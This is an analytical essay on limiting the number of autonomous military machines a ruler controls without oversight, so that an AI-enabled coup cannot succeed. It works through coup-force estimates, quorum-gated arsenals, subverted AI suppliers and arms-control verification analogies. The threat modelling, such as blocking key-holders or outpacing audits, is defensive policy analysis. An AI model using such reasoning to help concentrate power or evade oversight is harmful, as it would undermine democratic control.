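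Cameras and records are good for tracking where people went and whom they called, but less good for identifying who inside a ministry is secretly working against the ruler. An informer in the same office might know, but he might also lie to protect a colleague.

Jailers would be harder to replace, since someone has to feed, move and question prisoners. If a ruler detained 30,000 people and needed one jailer for every ten, he would need 3,000 jailers, ten times the size of his automated unit, and any of them could pass messages or open a door. He could avoid using jailers by killing people or by confining them to their homes under surveillance, and machines would make both easier. The need for jailers therefore limits how a small unit can repress people, but it does not guarantee that repression will fail.

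### Cheap drones on the other side

The population may not stay unarmed. Walter first thought that cheap drones would help citizens against an oppressive government, as they have helped Ukraine against a larger invader. Most American technical expertise is outside the Pentagon, and small groups can adapt faster than a military that must buy equipment through a slow bureaucracy.

Walter then changed her mind and concluded that the advantage would return to the government. A government would eventually learn, and it has more money, more factories and more control over communications. Citizens also face a different choice from the Ukrainians, who expected to lose their country if they stopped fighting. She suspects that many people would rather live under a domestic dictatorship than die resisting it.

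She reasons from one war to a different kind of war, and no government has yet fought a mass rebellion in the way she describes. But the delay she expects matters for a ruler with only 300 machines, because the government's advantage comes from mass-producing weapons and collecting data on everyone, which requires factories, technicians and time. Until he has these, he might face opponents who could build or buy more machines than he has.

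There is some evidence that a weaker side can keep up armed resistance with drones. *The Evolution of Ukraine's Asymmetrical Combat Tactics* (Sweetow, 2026) describes Ukraine as fighting both as a conventional army and as an insurgent force, including in areas that Russia has occupied since 2014. But a state supplies those insurgents with weapons and intelligence, and citizens who rose against their own government might have no such help.

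A movement that took up arms would also lose some of the advantages that have made unarmed campaigns effective. Fewer people would join, and police and officials who might have refused to act against a peaceful crowd could decide that the ruler was protecting them. In Chenoweth and Stephan's data, violent campaigns succeeded half as often as nonviolent ones. However, the ruler would need much more force to contain an armed rebellion than a demonstration, because he would have to guard roads, power stations and his own officials across the country.

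## Setting a limit on unchecked force

A ruler with 300 machines has far too few to hold down a country of 10 million people, but at first he only needs to take the seat of government and keep it long enough to grow stronger. He can then use the state's money to buy more machines, or appoint key-holders who will release the gated arsenal to him. A legislature that based its limit on the force needed for lasting repression would therefore set it much too high.

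The sufficient size for taking and keeping power is the larger of two numbers:

S = max(T, W)

T is the number of machines the ruler needs to take the seat of government, and W is the number he needs to withstand the gated machines that respond. The same machines do both jobs, so an assessor should not add T and W. If the ruler would lose machines while taking the buildings, the assessor should include those losses in W.

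The force needed for lasting repression matters to the limit only if the ruler cannot expand his force after seizing control. If nobody would build machines for him and the key-holders kept their posts whatever he did, he would have to start with a force large enough to rule the country, which could mean tens of thousands of machines. But a legislature shouldn't rely on these conditions, because it may lose its power to confirm new key-holders once the ruler closes it, and he could then appoint his own.

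### One country, worked through

The country in this example has 10 million people and an arsenal of 10,000 machines that need authorization. All the figures are invented, though the range for soldiers roughly follows past coups, from 60 paratroopers in Dahomey to 1,605 soldiers in South Korea's failed attempt. The low column lists the values that would let the smallest unit succeed.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
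|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers a human force would need to take the seat of government | 50 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Machines needed to replace one soldier | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Responding share | 0 | 5% | 30% |
| Unchecked machines needed to match one that responds | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Machines to take the seat of government (T)** | 25 | 300 | 3,000 |
| **Machines to withstand the response (W)** | 0 | 500 | 4,500 |
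| **Sufficient size (S)** | 25 | 500 | 4,500 |

T is the product of the first two inputs. W is the number of gated machines, 10,000, multiplied by the other two. Neither end of the range is likely, since the result is 25 only if three inputs are all at their lowest, and 4,500 only if two are both at their highest. An assessor can find out which input matters most by changing one at a time while holding the others at their middle values.

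| Input changed | Sufficient size at its low value | Sufficient size at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers needed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Machines per soldier | 500 | 600 |
| Responding share | 300 | 3,000 |
| Unchecked machines per responding machine | 300 | 750 |

The responding share has the largest effect, changing the sufficient size by a factor of ten. If nothing responds, however, the sufficient size is T, and the number of soldiers becomes the most important input, changing the result from 50 machines to 1,500. This is uncomfortable because past coups give only a rough idea of the number of soldiers for a large democracy.

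A slow approval rule reduces the share of the arsenal that can respond in time, so a smaller unchecked force is enough. Suppose again that the arsenal can bring 5 per cent of its machines into action each hour after approval, and that the coup is decided after two and a half hours. If the key-holders approve after half an hour, 1,000 machines respond and the ruler needs 1,000 to match them. If they take an hour and a half, he needs 500. Each further minute of delay reduces the number he needs by about eight, until it reaches the 300 he needs for the buildings however few machines respond.

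Blocked approval has the same effect as endless delay. In the earlier example, which had nine key-holders and a quorum of five, the chance of approval was 0.90 with everyone in place and 0.42 after three of them were detained. The sufficient size is therefore 500 machines if approval is given and 300 if it is blocked. The probability that the ruler's 300 machines would be enough is 0.10 before the detentions and 0.58 after them.

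### No one person and no one supplier

Davidson and colleagues propose that no single individual should be able to control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. They don't specify a number, and setting one requires an assumption about how much of the arsenal would respond. In the worked example, a cap of 400 machines meets the rule if 5 per cent of the arsenal responds, but breaks it if the key-holders approve no response.

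A numerical rule would also have to define control. A ruler controls the machines he commands, and he may also control those whose software he can change or whose commander he can dismiss at will. A cap on one person does little if a few people can pool their machines. If 300 machines were enough for a coup, a cap of 100 per officer would let three officers stage one, while a cap of 20 would require 15, any of whom might refuse or warn someone. A legislature could decide how many conspirators a coup should require, then set the cap by dividing the number of machines sufficient for a coup by that figure.

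Anyone setting a limit must also decide what counts as a machine. A small scouting drone can hardly count the same as a large armed robot, and there must be rules for machines in storage, under repair or awaiting disposal. Arms-control negotiators have put much effort into such questions. Ifft, in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, counts 124 definitions in START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons.

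Davidson and colleagues also want several suppliers of autonomous military systems, so that no single supplier could stage a coup by subverting its own machines. Dividing the arsenal among a few companies is not enough to prevent this. If three companies each supply a third of the 10,000 machines, one that secretly controls its share has about 3,333 machines that need nobody's approval. If 5 per cent of the other two companies' machines respond, only about 333 machines oppose them.

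If all suppliers had equal shares, 21 would be needed before the machines responding from the other 20 matched those of the supplier that had turned. Three suppliers would be enough only if half of the remaining machines responded in time. Balance among suppliers is therefore a much weaker safeguard when the rest of the arsenal has to wait for a quorum.

Counting companies can also overstate the number of independent suppliers. As Davidson and colleagues point out, several contractors might design their machines with AI from the same project, perhaps because they could not compete without it. Anyone who subverted that project's AI might then control all of their machines. Auditors should therefore treat companies that share an AI project as a single supplier.

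Davidson and colleagues give more weight to what a machine could do than to its intended purpose, so their proposals also cover robots that nobody bought as weapons. They want similar safeguards for any group of general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a force able to stage a coup. They want even closer oversight of factories that could make such weapons, including ordinary drone factories that could quickly and discreetly switch to making them.

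Suppose a ministry under the ruler has 2,000 unarmed delivery robots and could convert a tenth of them within a month. If the auditors and the legislature would need more than a month to notice and stop the conversion, they should count those 200 now, along with his 300 machines. They should also check purchases made outside the usual channels. Davidson and colleagues warn that a head of state could abuse procurement procedures to build a personal guard, and they cite the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit projects as an example of military buying with less oversight.

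### Two ways to set a limit in arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture.

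The agency also estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into the metal parts of a weapon, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A legislature could similarly sort machines into those that already carry weapons, those that someone could arm within days, and those that would take months to arm.

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material in one action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. A ruler could likewise move 300 machines out of the arsenal that needs authorization in a day, or five a week for 60 weeks. When the agency analyses how a state with comprehensive safeguards could obtain weapons material, it doesn't judge whether the state intends to. A legislature that took the same approach could enforce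 a limit on unchecked machines without accusing the ruler of planning a coup.

The United States has judged some treaties by a different standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), it considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard does not set a fixed limit, because the slower the response, the smaller the violation that could be decisive.

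Both methods are useful here. The number of machines needed to take the seat of government, T, resembles a significant quantity, because it depends little on the size of the arsenal. The number needed to withstand a response, W, fits the American standard better. Either way, the ceiling has to be lower than the sufficient size, because the unit can grow before anyone stops it:

ceiling = S − (machines added per week × weeks needed to detect and stop the growth).

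Suppose the assessor sets S at 300, since the key-holders might approve nothing. The ruler can add 20 machines a week, the auditors would notice within four weeks, and the legislature would need another six to stop him. He could add 200 in those ten weeks, so the ceiling should be 100. If the auditors needed 13 weeks to notice, he could add 380, which is more than S, so no ceiling would be low enough. The legislature would then have to audit more often or limit how quickly he could buy machines.

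Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that the agency's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower. He also criticised its goal of detecting the diversion of such material within a month if it had not been in a reactor. A state might need only 7 to 10 days to turn the metal into weapon parts, and Cochran thought even a month was too short for diplomatic pressure to work. An advisory group proposed the quantities in 1977 as provisional guidelines, yet the agency's 2022 glossary still gives 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 for highly enriched uranium. A legislature that adopts a number for machines should therefore also set a date for reviewing it.

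Even honest accounts leave small gaps. Cochran estimated that the unexplained differences in a reprocessing plant's accounts equal 0.5 to 1 per cent of the material it handles. In a large plant, that could hide a significant quantity of plutonium in about a month. In an arsenal of 10,000 machines, a counting error of 1 per cent is 100 machines, a third of what the ruler needs to take the seat of government.

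Detecting a violation may not lead anyone to stop it, either. Ifft calls effective responses to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification. Podvig and Woolf (2019) found in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control* that success in settling compliance disputes often depended more on politics than on technical questions. If a ruler's party controls the legislature, six weeks may be a very optimistic estimate for stopping him.

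### Where the comparison fails

Eight undeclared kilograms of plutonium would be alarming anywhere, because plutonium is scarce and hard to make. Drones, however, are common and cheap, and police forces, farms and delivery companies can own them lawfully. The ruler's 300 machines would be less than 1.5 per cent of the ground robots that Ukraine ordered in the first eight months of 2026. An inspector who finds 300 machines therefore learns very little unless he also finds out whose orders they follow.

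He may not be able to tell by looking at them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. AI systems have no comparable test that experts generally accept. A gated machine and an unchecked one may differ only in their software, and an update could turn one into the other in minutes, so even a weekly audit would be too slow.

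Fujimoto and Benz draw mainly on nuclear arms control, but they see similar difficulties in verifying the treaty that bans biological weapons. That treaty has no formal verification system despite decades of negotiation. They attribute this to the mix of private and government laboratories, the worldwide spread of the necessary skills, and the many peaceful uses of the same research. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

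A legislature has some advantages over a foreign inspector because it can pass laws that give auditors access to software, contracts and records of orders. But domestic auditors may owe their jobs to the ruler, while treaty inspectors do not usually work for the government they inspect. Countries that want an effective limit would have to protect the auditors' appointments as carefully as those of the key-holders.

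### A lower ceiling or a faster response

A state can make a coup harder by lowering the limit on unchecked machines or by speeding up the force that needs authorization. The table compares these remedies using the middle values as if they were exact.

| Unchecked machines | Gated machines that respond, if approved | Ruler's chance of success, nine key-holders in place | Chance after three are removed |
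|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 600 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| 600 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Doubling the response from 500 machines helps a great deal against an unchecked force of 600, but it doesn't help against 300, because 500 would already defeat them. With the smaller force, the remaining danger is that the key-holders release nothing. Limiting the unchecked force to 100 removes that danger if the ruler needs 300 to take the seat of government. If he needs only 50, a limit of 100 still leaves him enough.

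A state could speed up approval by lowering the quorum from five to three of the nine, but in the earlier example this would raise the chance of an unlawful release from 0.02 to 0.26. Rehearsals and reliable communications would save time without increasing that risk.

A ceiling's main weakness is that it works only on machines the auditors know about. If the ruler secretly controls another 500, only a response can stop them. Davidson and colleagues also warn that rules with serious drawbacks are harder to introduce and easier for a leader to remove. But they think many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A ceiling removes that opportunity long before a crisis, while a fast response has to work during one. Legislators should therefore lower the ceiling first and use the faster response to stop any machines the auditors miss.

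### Police, bodyguards and border forces

A machine that protects a minister cannot wait for five officials to approve its response while someone attacks him. Police and border forces also face emergencies that last only minutes. These are good reasons to let some machines act without group approval. Setting the limit at zero would probably lead agencies to seek exemptions that nobody counted.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited a similar exemption. Its overall limits included 60,000 armoured combat vehicles (FCDO, 1993). According to *Article IX*, part of a commentary on the treaty, infantry fighting vehicles held by internal-security forces did not count towards the limits unless a state had more than 1,000 of them. Tanks, artillery and combat aircraft counted regardless of who held them. A state that transferred weapons from its army to its internal-security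 forces had to notify the other states by the day the transfer took effect.

A legislature could copy most of this arrangement, but not its figure of 1,000 exempt vehicles. That was small next to a limit of 60,000, and the exemption was meant to stop governments from hiding weapons from one another. A government would probably need far fewer than 1,000 armoured vehicles to overpower its own parliament.

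Exemptions also add up. If the police, the bodyguards and the border force are each allowed 100 unchecked machines, a ruler who can command all three has 300. The limit therefore has to apply to the total that one person can direct, whichever agency owns the machines.

The machines' location also matters. Those on a distant border could not reach the capital in time for a coup lasting two and a half hours, although they could help the ruler keep power in the following days. A state might allow 1,000 on the border and only 50 in the capital, and require notice before anyone moved them. The European treaty required states to give 42 days' notice before taking weapons out of designated storage sites, except for limited numbers that needed maintenance. The legislature in the example needed the same six weeks.

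### Errors that make a unit look harmless

An inventory should record how many people each unit needs and who can change its software, though some auditors will count only the hardware. Suppose it takes 300 machines to seize the seat of government. A unit with 600 machines that each need an operator is twice the necessary size, but the ruler would have to find 600 willing people to use all of it. A unit with 200 machines that four people can direct is too small, but 100 more machines and perhaps two more people could make it sufficient.

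If only 5 per cent of the state's arsenal responds, its advantage over the ruler's 300 machines is less than 2 to 1. People can easily assume that the whole arsenal will respond, which would make the advantage 33 to 1.

A single threshold for every aim can be too high for some aims and too low for others. The ruler's 300 machines would look harmless next to the 200,000 people that a long occupation of the country might take. But if a legislature applied the ceiling of 100 machines that suits the capital to a border 2,000 kilometres long, the border force would have only one machine for every 20 kilometres, which would give it good reason to demand an exemption.
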